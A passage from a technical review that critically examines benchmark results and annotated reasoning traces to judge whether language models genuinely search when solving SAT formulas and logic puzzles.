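Accuracy is more informative here. When the verdicts on the formula and the graph differed, the formula verdict was right 73% of the time, compared with only 53% when the verdicts on the formula and the packing puzzle differed. GPT-5's differentiation rate with 25 variables fell from 79% on formulas to about 27% on graphs, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses.

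GPT-5's accuracy may have fallen because its method depended on the familiar clause notation, or because the graphs are much larger than the formulas. In the textbook translation, a formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses becomes a graph with 320 points and 565 lines. A person who solved the formula easily might also fail on the graph, unless they noticed the triangles and translated them back into clauses.

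### Unsolvable puzzles told as stories

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, built a collection of 2,100 logic puzzles, half of them unsolvable. They generated SAT formulas and had GPT-4o turn each one into a story, for example about which musicians perform in which genres. They rated puzzles with 4 to 19 clauses as easy, 20 to 30 as medium and 31 to 50 as hard. These are some of the scores on the hard puzzles, with a last column that multiplies the two percentages to estimate how often each model would get both halves of a pair right if its errors were independent:

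| Model | Solvable | Unsolvable | Estimate for pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% | 15% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 85.4% | 19.6% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.4% | 74.3% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% | 60% |

GPT-4o called about 81% of the hard puzzles solvable whether they were or not. Its average accuracy over the solvable and unsolvable ones was exactly 50%, so its answers gave no indication of which were which. o4-mini, the best model overall, distinguished between them quite well, identifying 65% of the unsolvable puzzles while wrongly calling only 9% of the solvable ones unsolvable. Wei and colleagues emphasise that 65% is close to the 50% of a random guess, but that comparison understates o4-mini's performance because it leaves out the solvable puzzles.

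R1 had the opposite bias. It declared 29% of the solvable hard puzzles unsolvable, a mistake one would expect from a model that tries several branches and stops too early. Wei and colleagues tested 22 models, whose average accuracy was much lower on hard unsolvable puzzles (39%) than on hard solvable ones (67%). They suggest this is because proving unsolvability may require searching all $2^n$ assignments.

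The puzzles probably take less work than that explanation implies. They have 35.8 variables on average but only 20.6 clauses. If a set of clauses is contradictory, but removing any one of them would make it solvable, the set has more clauses than variables. In an unsolvable puzzle with 21 clauses, the contradiction therefore involves at most 20 variables, and the others are irrelevant. Finding the contradictory part may be difficult, but it doesn't require trying all the assignments to 36 variables. The bias towards "solvable" that Zhang and colleagues found could account for much of the gap.

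Models also sometimes answer "solvable" correctly without finding a solution. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o extract an assignment from each model's explanation and check it against the clauses. Averaged across difficulty levels, o4-mini gave the correct verdict on 95.0% of solvable puzzles and a working assignment on 73.2%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 83.0% and 46.1%. GPT-4o sometimes missed part of an assignment, so the true gaps may be somewhat smaller, but a human check of 100 examples found it correct 93% of the time.

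### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do well on the same puzzles. In *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, October 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 answered 93.0% of 525 SATBench puzzles correctly and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 56.0%, not much more than a model would score by always answering "solvable".

The best 2025 score was o4-mini's 89.4%, an average that gives the easy, medium and hard levels equal weight. The percentages that Wei and colleagues published imply that more than half of the puzzles were easy, and that o4-mini would have scored about 91% if every puzzle counted equally. The improvement in the total is therefore small, partly because the total was already high.

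A model can have an overall score this high and still have a serious weakness. Hard unsolvable puzzles make up about 13% of the collection. If all of Claude Sonnet 5's errors were on those puzzles, it would get fewer than half of them right. Its errors are probably spread more widely, but we can't tell from the overall score, which combines solvable and unsolvable puzzles.

Sun and Meel's highest score, 97.2%, came from a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained to write programs for a conventional solver. The solver does the search, so this score mainly measures how well the model translates stories into formulas. When they stopped rewarding correct translation in one version of the training, the model still gave the right verdict 91.2% of the time, but only 80.6% of its formulas were equivalent to the originals. So in at least a tenth of cases, it was right even though it gave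 the solver a wrong formula or none.

On Enigmata, a more varied collection that requires complete solutions, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 72.5% of 1,901 puzzles and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 70.9%. Enigmata's logic category combines knights-and-knaves puzzles, grid puzzles such as matching people to houses and pets, and questions about whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75.6% in this category and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well on the puzzles labelled hard (73.2%) as on those labelled easy (72.0%), so the labels don't capture what makes these puzzles difficult for it.

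### Sudden drops in accuracy

Researchers have also taken the steep fall in accuracy on larger puzzles as evidence against genuine reasoning. The best-known example is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Apple's finding as that reasoning models fail abruptly beyond a certain level of complexity, and often write less even though they have tokens to spare. Utsho and colleagues report similar collapses on nine kinds of puzzle, including SAT and Sudoku, and argue that a model which really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually. Their own formula undermines this argument. If each move is correct with probability p, a solution with L moves is correct with probability $p^L$, and the Tower of Hanoi with n disks needs $2^n-1$ moves. A model that makes 99.9% of its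 moves correctly would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks and 2% of the time with twelve, using the same method. Some river-crossing puzzles have no solution at all, such as the version with six pairs of people and a boat for three, so a test that adds pairs without enlarging the boat may count an impossible task as the model's failure. Compounding errors and unsolvable puzzles don't as easily explain why models reason less on harder puzzles, since a model carrying out a longer search should write more.

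### Reasoning length and search effort

If a model's text records a search, it should be longest near the threshold, like a DPLL run, and shorter beyond it. Hazra and colleagues found that R1's reasoning got longer as the number of clauses per variable rose, but stayed long well beyond the threshold. They attribute the continued length to R1 trying several strategies before concluding that a formula has no solution.

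Longer input may also be part of the reason. A ten-variable formula has 43 clauses near the threshold and 110 at the highest ratio in the test, so going through the clauses once takes more than twice as much text. Separating the two effects would require formulas with the same number of clauses but different DPLL running times. Even then, trace length would be an uncertain guide, since the small maze models of Palod and colleagues produced some of their longest traces on the easiest mazes.

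Zhang and colleagues asked models to report how many branches and backtracks their search involved. The solver's count of branches peaked near the threshold, while the models' reported counts were mostly low or fluctuated without a peak there. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models weren't searching as a solver does. But a model could search and miscount its branches, or invent a number because it was told to give one. Counting the branches in the reasoning itself would be a better test.

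### Different methods with the same score

Even a very high score on matched pairs wouldn't establish systematic search. Suppose a program starts from a random assignment, keeps changing one variable at a time to satisfy more clauses, and answers "unsolvable" if it hasn't found a solution after 1,000 changes. It is always right about unsolvable formulas, since it can't find a solution where there is none. If it solves 95% of the solvable ones, its differentiation rate is 95%, even though it never rules out any possibilities. To detect this, a test would have to examine the program's justification for answering "unsolvable", since the program can supply a working assignment whenever it answers "solvable".

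A low score doesn't rule out search either, because occasional mistakes can ruin a long DPLL run. GPT-5's time-outs at 50 variables could come from a proper search that takes too long or from a method that stops working at that size. When a model's reasoning is available, the steps can help distinguish these cases, because an unfinished search leaves different branches open than an abandoned one.

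## Reading a model's reasoning as a search tree

A reader can redraw a model's reasoning as a tree to find the branches it left open. Each guess starts a branch, and each deduction extends it. A contradiction closes the branch, and a retraction goes back to an earlier guess. For example, "Try a true. Then b and c are true, so d is true, and clause 4 fails. So a is false" becomes a closed branch under "a true" and an open one under "a false". The reader can then check whether each deduction follows from the clauses, whether each retraction removes everything that depended on the abandoned guess, and whether any branch was still open when the model answered that the puzzle was unsolvable.

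Two careful readers could draw different trees from the same text. "Let's see if we can set 6 to true" might be a guess, or it might be a check of the consequences before guessing. When a model retracts a guess, it seldom lists the other assignments it retracts with it, so the reader has to infer from later lines which ones it kept.

### What R1 and GPT-4o did with the same formula

Hazra and colleagues annotated DeepSeek R1's reasoning in this way and tried to match it to known search algorithms. They found that R1 looked for one-literal clauses and for pure literals (variables that occur with only one sign, so a solver can safely set them to match that sign). It counted how often each variable occurs, looked ahead before committing to a value, and did unit propagation. After a contradiction, it discussed which guess had caused it and often went straight back to that guess, skipping later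 guesses that hadn't contributed. They concluded that R1 had learned the logic of search and not just its style.

The main example is a formula with ten variables and 30 clauses. R1 and GPT-4o both declared it unsolvable, but 16 of the 1,024 possible assignments solve it.

GPT-4o went through the clauses in order and set a variable whenever a clause wasn't true yet. After making x₁₀, x₇ and x₃ true and x₄, x₆, x₅ and x₉ false, it reached (¬x₁₀ ∨ x₅ ∨ x₄), in which all three literals were false. It concluded that there was no solution because the variables were already fixed. But nothing had forced it to make x₁₀ and x₇ true, and there is a solution with x₁₀ true and x₇ false. GPT-4o never went back to try x₇ as false, so its reasoning forms a single path when drawn as a tree.

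R1's tree has several branches. This table checks its main moves against the clauses:

| R1's move | Check |
| --- | --- |
| x₁₀ false, x₇ true | legal guesses |
| x₉ false | forced by (¬x₉ ∨ x₁₀ ∨ ¬x₇) |
| x₅ true | legal guess |
| x₄ true | forced by (x₄ ∨ ¬x₇ ∨ ¬x₅) |
| x₆ true | legal guess |
| x₃ true, citing (¬x₆ ∨ ¬x₉ ∨ x₃) | not forced, because x₉ is false and the clause is already true |
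| contradiction over x₁, so x₆ false | the abandoned branch has no solution |
| x₂ false, citing (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₇ ∨ ¬x₃) | not forced, because "x₃ true" should have gone when R1 took back x₆ |
| contradiction over x₁, so x₅ false | the abandoned branch has no solution |
| x₄ false | forced by (x₉ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ x₅) |
| x₅ must be true, citing (¬x₁₀ ∨ x₅ ∨ x₄) | not forced, because x₁₀ is false and the clause is already true |
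| x₁₀ true | new branch, never finished |

The first two mistakes did no harm, because R1 was right to leave both branches, even though its reasons were wrong. With x₄, x₅ and x₇ true, correct unit propagation makes x₁, x₂ and x₃ true whichever value x₆ has, which violates the clause (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₇ ∨ ¬x₃).

The third mistake, the claim that x₅ must be true, led R1 to give up a branch that contains six solutions, including the one in which x₇ is true and every other variable is false. R1 had just set x₅ to false, so the claim looked like a contradiction. R1 then turned to the branch where x₁₀ is true, which contains one more solution, but stopped before it had explored that branch. It wrote that every path it tried seemed to lead to a contradiction, so the formula might be unsatisfiable.

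### How much the annotation shows

Unlike GPT-4o, R1 clearly went back to specific earlier points, named them correctly and tried the other value. But some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

R1 was right to abandon two branches. Each one sets the six variables x₄, x₅, x₆, x₇, x₉ and x₁₀, and 56 of the 64 ways to set them rule out every solution. A model that abandoned branches at random after setting these six variables would be right seven times out of eight, so two correct decisions are only weak evidence that R1 can recognise a dead end.

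It is also doubtful that R1 used the heuristics attributed to it. Hazra and colleagues label R1's counting of variables as a known solver rule, which prefers variables that occur most often in the shortest clauses. All the clauses had three literals at that point, so R1 was just counting occurrences, which anyone might do. The count also doesn't seem to have determined R1's first guess. The variables x₄ and x₆ each occur in 16 clauses, while x₁₀, the one R1 started with, occurs in seven. R1 may have chosen x₁₀ because six of those seven occurrences are negated, so setting it to false makes six clauses true at once. A reader who labels the passage "heuristic usage" records that R1 mentioned a rule, but would still have to check whether R1 followed it.

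R1 looks for pure literals, though this formula has none. According to *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011), a survey of SAT solving, programmers generally leave the pure-literal rule out of real DPLL solvers because applying it takes a lot of computation. R1's text therefore resembles a textbook description of DPLL more than a solver's log, which suggests that its vocabulary comes from such descriptions. This isn't evidence against search, because the rule is sound and a person working by hand might well try it.

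Hazra and colleagues also published an annotated trace for one of their food-ordering puzzles. The puzzle had no solution, but R1 returned an order anyway. Its reasoning was less organised than on the bare formula and included some local search, repairing a complete proposal piece by piece. Hazra and colleagues infer that R1's ability to search still depends on a familiar input format.

The annotation is qualitative. Hazra and colleagues describe R1's behaviour as consistent, but they don't report how often each behaviour occurred or whether a second reader would have drawn the same trees. Both of the annotated R1 traces end in wrong answers, so we can't tell from them whether R1's correct answers come from less flawed searches or from equally flawed ones that happened to reach the right answer.

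### Three conditions for systematic exploration

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, reach a more negative conclusion about reasoning models, including R1. They treat a problem as a set of states with rules about which state can follow which, and call an exploration systematic if it meets three conditions:

- Validity: every step follows the rules.
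- Effectiveness: the exploration reaches at least one solution.
- Necessity: no part is superfluous. Removing any part would break the sequence or lose a solution or a dead end.

The second condition makes this definition a poor fit for logic puzzles. A flawless DPLL run on an unsolvable formula doesn't count as systematic because it never reaches a solution, even though it is the clearest example of exhaustive search. But a lucky guesser who goes straight to a solution without backtracking meets all three conditions. The definition therefore identifies good solution records better than it identifies search procedures.

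Their catalogue of failures is more useful:

| Failure | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Boundary violation | explores something outside the problem, such as a position beyond the end of a string |
| Procedure omission | stops early or skips part of the search space |
| Incorrect backtracking | returns to the wrong point or restores an outdated state |
| State revisitation | tries something again that it has already ruled out |
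| Infinite self-loop | repeats the same few attempts until it runs out of tokens |
| State staleness | reasons from a fact that an earlier step has changed |
| Execution error | miscalculates or misreads something |
| Unfaithful conclusion | gives an answer that contradicts or ignores its own reasoning |

R1's failed search contains at least three of these. Misreading a clause that was already true is an execution error, relying on x₃ after undoing it is state staleness (or incorrect backtracking, since the two overlap), and leaving the "x₁₀ true" branch unfinished is procedure omission. Some failures matter much more than others, since a single omission can produce a false "no solution", while revisiting a state only wastes tokens.

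Lu and colleagues illustrate each failure with a case study. Several come from the 24 game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). In another run, a model alternated between two failed attempts about 90 times and never gave an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations but listed only a few when asked to summarise its attempts.

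They suggest that models backtrack incorrectly because a chain of thought is linear and has no stack, the structure a program uses to store the points it has to return to. That can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer that Pan and colleagues built by hand has no stack either and still backtracks correctly.

Lu and colleagues asked six models to list all the distinct orderings of a list with repeated elements. Every model found a smaller share of them as the number of orderings grew, and the smaller models declined sooner. This is evidence that the models don't cover large search spaces completely. But listing orderings involves no contradictions and no guesses to take back, and a model may also miss orderings because it stops early or runs out of tokens. None of the eight tasks in the paper is a SAT problem.

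### Omitting one branch in ten

Lu and colleagues also use a simple calculation to argue that a small chance of omitting a needed branch at each branch point makes a large search likely to fail. If a language model keeps the needed branch with probability 0.9 each time, its chance of keeping all the needed branches across 20 branch points is only about 12%, as in Phua and colleagues' calculation for searches that wrongly retreat.

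Having several solutions helps. If a tree of depth d has m solutions and the model keeps each needed branch with probability q, Lu and colleagues give the chance of finding at least one as

$$1-\left(1-q^{\,d-1}\right)^m.$$

With q = 0.9 and eight solutions, the chance of finding at least one is 99.9% when each solution needs five branches, 65% when it needs 20 and 11% when it needs 40. A model that omits a tenth of its branches can therefore score almost perfectly on a benchmark of small puzzles and fail on larger ones, with no change in how it works.

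The formula treats the solutions as independent, which is often too optimistic. If all eight solutions share their first 17 branch points, the chance of reaching any of them is at most 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. In the logic formula R1 was given, six of the 16 solutions shared the same values for x₁₀, x₇, x₉, x₅ and x₄, and one bad deduction ruled out all six.

The argument supports the warning about small benchmarks but not the label "wanderer". A model that follows DPLL but occasionally misreads a clause would produce the same curve. Raising the chance of keeping each branch from 90% to 99% raises the chance of keeping all 20 from 12% to 82%, so a wanderer and a fairly good searcher may differ only in their error rates.

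### GPT-5 and the one-literal clauses

A more favourable example comes from *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a collection of computer-generated reasoning problems. Under the heading "systematic search success", the paper presents GPT-5's response to a 3-SAT problem with 12 variables and 52 clauses. The response gives DPLL as the method to be used. GPT-5 sets x₇ to true because clause 23 consists only of x₇, and x₉ to false because clause 31 consists only of ¬x₉. It then sets two pure literals, tries values for the remaining variables and ends with an assignment that the response describes as satisfying all 52 clauses.

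The first step is odd because unit propagation has nothing to start from when every clause in the formula has three literals. Before the first guess, no literal is false, so propagation can start only from a clause written with a single literal. R1's output includes this observation about its own formula and then continues.

Srivastava and colleagues print only three of the 52 clauses, each with three literals, so a reader can't check whether the one-literal clauses 23 and 31 exist. Both also appear in the response from OpenAI's o3 in the same case study, and two models are unlikely to have produced them independently if they weren't in the formula. That response also includes a clause with two literals. The formula may therefore have mixed clause lengths, which one of the benchmark's SAT variants allows, and the "3-SAT" label may be loose or wrong. But the benchmark's closest listed settings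 for 12 variables have 48 or 54 clauses, not 52.

The pure literals are also surprising. Only about one in a thousand random 3-SAT formulas of this size would have two variables that each occur with only one sign after the first step. The benchmark can generate formulas with skewed signs, which would make this more likely.

Even if all the clauses exist, the example shows very little search. After the first two steps, only eight variables have no value. GPT-5 then tries "x₁ true" and "x₂ true", and the printed response skips from there to the last step, with a note in square brackets that it continues systematically. No contradiction or retraction appears. Srivastava and colleagues count 18 decision steps, which might mean that GPT-5 took back some guesses or that they also counted deductions. The bracketed notes replace the steps a reader would need to draw the tree.

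It is also unclear whether the response is typical. The paper lists it as 2,847 tokens long, but reports an average of 146 tokens for GPT-5's SAT answers. In one table, GPT-5 solved 100% of the SAT problems, while in another it solved 41.2% without tools and 68.9% when it could run code. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of GPT-5 and o3, so the printed text is probably an account written for the user. The final assignment satisfies the three printed clauses, as most assignments would.

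Srivastava and colleagues conclude that both models know DPLL and execute it successfully. In the example, GPT-5 describes DPLL's steps in the right order and applies them to particular variables, which supports the claim that the models know the algorithm. But nothing in the printed response shows that GPT-5's answer came from those steps.

### Imperfect search or imitation

There are two ways to read traces like R1's. The model may be searching, but misreading clauses, losing track of assignments and stopping before the search is complete. Or it may be producing text that resembles a search, while the answer comes from something else, such as a guess based on whether the formula looks solvable.

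R1's trace fits the first reading somewhat better. Most of its deductions follow from the clauses, it backtracks to guesses it actually made, and its wrong answer can be traced to one bad deduction and one unfinished branch. The accuracy tests also support this reading, since R1's success hardly depended on how many solutions a formula had. GPT-5's printed response fits either reading.

A bookkeeping error doesn't settle whether a model is searching, and such errors are harder to diagnose than they look. In a Sudoku example from *BeyondBench*, a small Qwen reasoning model considers 1 and 5 for a cell in the fifth row, chooses 1 because it "seems cleaner", and later can't tell which digits it had confirmed and which it had only supposed. Srivastava and colleagues blame its handling of backtracking, but the fifth row already had a printed 1, so the guess was illegal from the start. They also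 report that 87.6% of reasoning models' attempts at self-correction introduced new errors. That figure comes only from failed runs, so it doesn't show how often self-correction works in general.

The two readings make different predictions, including about when a model will claim that a clause forces a value. If the model is searching but sometimes misreads clauses, it should make this claim much more often when the clause does force the value than when the clause is already satisfied. If the model is imitating the phrasing, it should make the claim nearly as often in both cases. To measure this, an annotator has to record the cases where the model could have made the claim but didn't, as well as the claims it made.

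A similar test is to measure how often the branches a model abandons are dead, meaning they contain no solution, and compare that with the share of all branches that are dead. For R1's formula that share is seven out of eight, so the model's abandoned branches would have to be dead more often than that. Formulas with many solutions are better for this test, because abandoning branches at random would be wrong more often.

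The most informative test is probably to compare the tree with the verdict. If the search produces the answer, a correct "no solution" should usually follow a tree in which every branch is closed for a valid reason, and a wrong one should follow a tree with a gap where the solutions are. If correct and incorrect verdicts follow trees with equally many gaps, the verdict must come from something else. Settling this would take hundreds of traces with both kinds of verdict rather than a few annotated failures, and that is more than anyone is likely to annotate by hand.

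## Checking every written step by machine

A program can check thousands of steps in the time a person needs for one trace, but it can't check prose. Something, usually another language model, must first split the text into separate claims in a fixed format, such as "b is true", and label each one as stated outright or dependent on a guess. A solver or a puzzle engine, which is a program that contains the puzzle's rules and solution, can then judge the claims. Only this last stage is exact, and it can't correct claims misread in the earlier stages.

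### Claims made under a guess

The flawed narration of the six-clause puzzle begins with a passage that contains no mistakes: "Try a true. Then b and c are true, so d is true, and clause 4 fails. So a is false." A program that ignored the guess would still object to most of it:

| Text | Judged without the guess | Judged under the guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Try a true" | false in both solutions | a guess, so there is nothing to judge |
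| "b and c are true" | false in both solutions | follows from clauses 1 and 2 |
| "d is true" | true in only one of the two solutions | follows from clause 3 |
| "clause 4 fails" | wrong, because the formula has solutions | correct |
| "So a is false" | follows from the formula | no longer under the guess |

When a model makes a claim under a guess, the checking program should test whether the clauses and the guess together imply it. The guess no longer applies once the text backtracks. A program that doesn't track when a guess applies may reject sound deductions, or keep treating "b is true" as established after the model has taken back "a is true". DeepSeek R1 made the second mistake itself when it kept using a value for x₃ that it should have given up.

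### True conclusions with bad reasons

Even with perfect labels, a solver may accept a bad step. Adding the clause (c∨d) to the six-clause puzzle leaves only the solution with b false. The narrator later says, "Since a is false, clause 1 makes b false." A solver that tests only whether the clauses imply "b is false" will now accept this step, although clause 1 doesn't restrict b once a is false.

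When a puzzle has exactly one solution, as ordinary Sudokus and most grid puzzles do, a statement follows from the clues exactly when it is true in that solution. A model that had memorised the solution could copy it out one cell at a time, and every line would pass a check that it follows from the clues. To establish that a trace is valid, a checker also has to test whether the particular clauses and earlier claims given as the reason for each step are enough for its conclusion.

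### From a trace to a graph

In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) try to recover the reasons as well as the claims. Their benchmark has 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 solved 84% of the puzzles at the lowest level and 6% at the highest, where three open models solved at most 1%. But all four models failed every "easy" Sudoku, while three solved at least four of the five "normal" ones, so something other than difficulty must have affected the results.

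The trace analysis covers only Tents, one of the 21 puzzles. The player places a tent next to each tree so that no two tents touch and each row and column contains the number of tents shown at the edge of the grid. GPT-5.2, helped by a pattern-matching program, splits a model's reasoning into claims, such as that a cell contains a tent or that a tree has only two places left for its tent. It labels each claim as given, derived or tentative and assigns it to the main line of reasoning or to a numbered branch.

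A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then looks for the rule and the earlier claims used to derive each claim. The premises must come from the same branch as the conclusion. The one exception is a rule that uses claims inside a branch to draw a conclusion in the main line, as in "So a is false". The result is a graph with arrows from premises to conclusions.

The puzzle engine checks claims about tents against the solution, and claims about the clues against the puzzle. It doesn't count a guess as an error if the trace refutes the branch that the guess opened. It skips claims about the current position, such as "row 3 needs two more tents", because checking them would require reconstructing the grid at that point. The skipped claims make up less than 15% of claims on average.

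The engine checks whether claims are true, but no program checks the arrows, which are GPT-5-mini's interpretation of the trace. A trace could therefore have only true claims and still contain illegal steps.

### Measuring how direct an argument is

Berdoz and colleagues use the graph to define what they call reasoning-flow efficiency. Suppose that one unit of weight is divided equally among the claims that have no premises. Each claim passes its weight on in equal shares to the claims derived from it, until the weight reaches claims that lead nowhere further. Let p(v) be claim v's share of all the weight that passes through the graph. The entropy

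$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

is high when the weight is spread over many claims and low when it is concentrated on a few. The efficiency is

$$\eta=\frac{\log|V|-H}{\log|V|-\log|C^*|},$$

where |V| is the number of claims in the graph and |C*| is the number needed to state the solution. For example, take a graph with 16 claims and a solution that needs four. If the weight is spread evenly over all 16 claims, the efficiency is 0. If it is spread evenly over eight, the efficiency is ½, and over four, it is 1.

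This measure reflects how direct an argument is rather than how good the search was. Every dead end adds claims that take weight away from the solution, so a flawless DPLL run with many failed branches will usually score lower than a memorised answer with a short justification. A low score is therefore no evidence that a model isn't searching. The measure is also undefined for unsolvable puzzles, because they have no solution to state.

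### Length, checking and first errors

The main results come from 85 solved Tents puzzles, on grids from 4×4 to 7×7, with traces from Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. Across all three models, the number of tokens had almost no correlation with efficiency (r = −0.05), and Berdoz and colleagues conclude that length is a poor proxy for the quality of reasoning. But the models differed. The correlation was about −0.40 for both Qwen3 and DeepSeek, meaning their longer traces tended to be less direct, and +0.18 for Kimi. Only the figure for Qwen3 was statistically significant.

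Longer traces also had more verification relative to the argument for the solution (r = 0.53). "Verification" here mostly means claims derived from part of the solution that don't help establish any other part. This includes both careful final checks and aimless repetition.

Traces in which the first false claim came later were somewhat more efficient (r = 0.28, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). Berdoz and colleagues also compared ten failed traces with 35 solved ones. On average, the first false claim came 18% of the way down the graph in the failed traces and 37% of the way down in the solved ones. We'd expect this difference if early mistakes spoil later deductions, but there were only ten failed traces.

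Even in the solved traces, about one in ten of the claims the engine checked was false. Some of these may follow from guesses that the extractor mistook for assertions. In the other cases, the model must have corrected the false claim or reached the answer without relying on it, and the graph alone doesn't show which.

### Errors in the extraction

Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 rule applications by hand and found 151 of them (75.5%) fully correct. Most of the others lacked a premise. If errors are independent, all the rule applications in a chain of five will be correct only about a quarter of the time. This accuracy may be good enough to compare averages over many graphs, but it is far too low to certify a particular proof.

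The efficiency score also depends on which model extracts the claims. In Berdoz and colleagues' detailed results, the Qwen3 traces scored 0.15 when GPT-5.2 extracted the claims and 0.29 when Qwen3 did, although they report that the score varied by only 1.9% across six extractors. Including the claims that state the final answer raises scores from about 0.15 to more than 0.8. Scores are therefore comparable only if the extractor and the counting rules are the same.

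### What wrong traces spend their sentences on

Labeling the kind of step each sentence describes takes less work than checking whether the sentence is true. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) used text patterns to sort the sentences of SAT traces into planning, assigning values, checking clauses, backtracking, finishing, and other. They then compared wrong and correct traces for the same formula and prompt, at difficulty levels where a model solved between 30% and 90% of the formulas.

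Sourav and Balwani's main comparison has 105 pairs in which Llama3-8B was wrong and Qwen3-14B was right. The wrong traces devoted a larger share of their sentences to checking clauses, repeated recent patterns of steps more often, and began to state the answer 77% of the way through, compared with 90% for the correct ones. Both models mentioned about the same share of the clauses. Sourav and Balwani call this "premature verification collapse", meaning that the model settles into checking before it has explored enough to support an answer.

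The pattern may owe more to the two models' writing styles than to failure, as their other comparisons suggest. Each cell gives the figure for wrong traces first:

| Wrong and correct traces | Sentences checking clauses | Repetition rate | Sentences backtracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B | 61%, 49% | 0.56, 0.45 | 4%, 2% |
| Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B | 61%, 64% | 0.56, 0.56 | 4%, 1% |
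| Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B | 60%, 63% | 0.55, 0.56 | 4%, 2% |

Without Qwen, the wrong traces no longer contain more checking or noticeably more repetition than the correct ones. Sourav and Balwani accept that the pattern isn't universal, but they still describe repetition as a robust sign of failure, which the last two rows hardly support. Another reason for doubt is that Qwen's correct traces average exactly 60.00 sentences in two separate comparisons, which would be a strange coincidence unless something cut them off at 60.

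Backtracking was the only feature consistently more common in wrong traces than in correct ones, and this held within each of three models. It could be a result of errors, since a model on the wrong path has more to retract, or a cause of them, if the model abandons good branches. The labels don't show which, because they don't record whether a retraction was justified.

Sourav and Balwani also tried to predict failures from unfinished traces. Their score flagged 80% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the final answer, but only 36% of Llama3-70B's. They don't report how many correct traces it flagged, which matters because a detector that flagged every trace would catch all the failures.

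### Testing candidates where a proof is needed

At comparable difficulty, Llama3-70B answered 53% of solvable formulas correctly and 16% of unsolvable ones. In 80% of its completed answers to unsolvable formulas, it claimed to have found a solution.

According to Sourav and Balwani, models mostly test candidate assignments in these wrong traces and search for contradictions less than in the correct traces. Testing a few candidates can't prove that a formula has no solution, but it should have prevented the false claims, since every assignment violates some clause of an unsolvable formula. A model that announces a solution must have skipped or misjudged the violated clause. The sentence labels can't show where this error occurred, but a solver could locate it automatically.

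Much of the difference between wrong and correct traces may also lie in how the models word their conclusions, which weakens the evidence that the two groups follow different methods. A score based on the pattern of steps separated the groups fairly well, with values between 0.80 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The values fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 when Sourav and Balwani removed the sentences that announce or commit to an answer.

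### A prompt that asks for a proof

If Llama3-70B fails because it chooses the wrong method, telling it to use the right one should help. Sourav and Balwani wrote a prompt telling the model to pick a variable, split into cases, draw the forced consequences and look for a clause that can't be satisfied. They also told it to claim a solution only after checking every clause. For comparison, they used a plain retry, in which they told the model that its previous answer may be incorrect and asked for another careful attempt.

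| Attempt | Correct verdicts | Earlier false solutions corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 13.3% | |
| Plain retry | 10.0% | 6 of 52 |
| Proof-search prompt | 85.0% | 44 of 52 |

The share of sentences that search for contradictions rose from 7% to 11%, so the prompt changed the text as well as the verdicts.

Sourav and Balwani point out that they used a solver to select the failures, and a user who doesn't know the answer couldn't tell when to apply the prompt. The proof-search prompt is also longer and more detailed than the plain retry, so part of the improvement might come from more explicit instructions of any kind.

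A more serious problem is that the prompt says the formula may be unsolvable, and every formula in the test was unsolvable. A model that always answered "unsolvable" would have scored 100%, because Sourav and Balwani graded only the verdict, not the argument for it. They don't report trying the same prompt on solvable formulas, or giving the hint without the method. If Llama3-70B still solved the solvable formulas with this prompt, the jump to 85% would be good evidence that it can carry out a search it doesn't attempt by default.

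The percentages also suggest that the original successes were partly luck. They fit a set of 60 formulas, of which the model first got eight right. On the plain retry, the model got six right, all from the 52 it had failed before, so it must have got all eight of the others wrong.

### Rewarding new deductions

Step checks can also serve as a training signal. In the maze experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final path sometimes made the traces less valid. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, reward the steps too. Their models translate the clues into a notation that the solver Z3 can read, then alternate between a sentence of explanation and a formal version of the same step. The solver sorts the formal steps as follows:

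- A step is valid if it follows from the clues and the general rules of the puzzle.
- A valid step is novel if earlier steps don't already imply it, and it doesn't merely restate a clue or a general rule.
- A step is contradictory if it can't be true together with the clues and the earlier accepted steps.

Without the novelty condition, a model could collect rewards by repeating "Bob lives in house 2". The total reward is

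$$R=0.15P+0.10F+0.60A+(0.5+0.5A)(0.40N+0.30S-0.15K).$$

P rewards output that the solver can parse, F rewards the right format, A is the accuracy of the answer, N rewards novel steps, S rewards steps consistent with the final solution, and K penalises contradictions. The part that depends on the steps applies only if the translated clues have a solution. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with perfect steps gets at most 0.60, while a correct answer in the right format gets 0.85 before any credit for its steps.

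The step rewards improved accuracy in all four models. This table compares them with the better of two training runs that rewarded the answer but not the logic of the steps:

| Model | Grid puzzles, answer only → with steps | Knights and knaves, answer only → with steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% → 54.0% | 73.6% → 85.3% |
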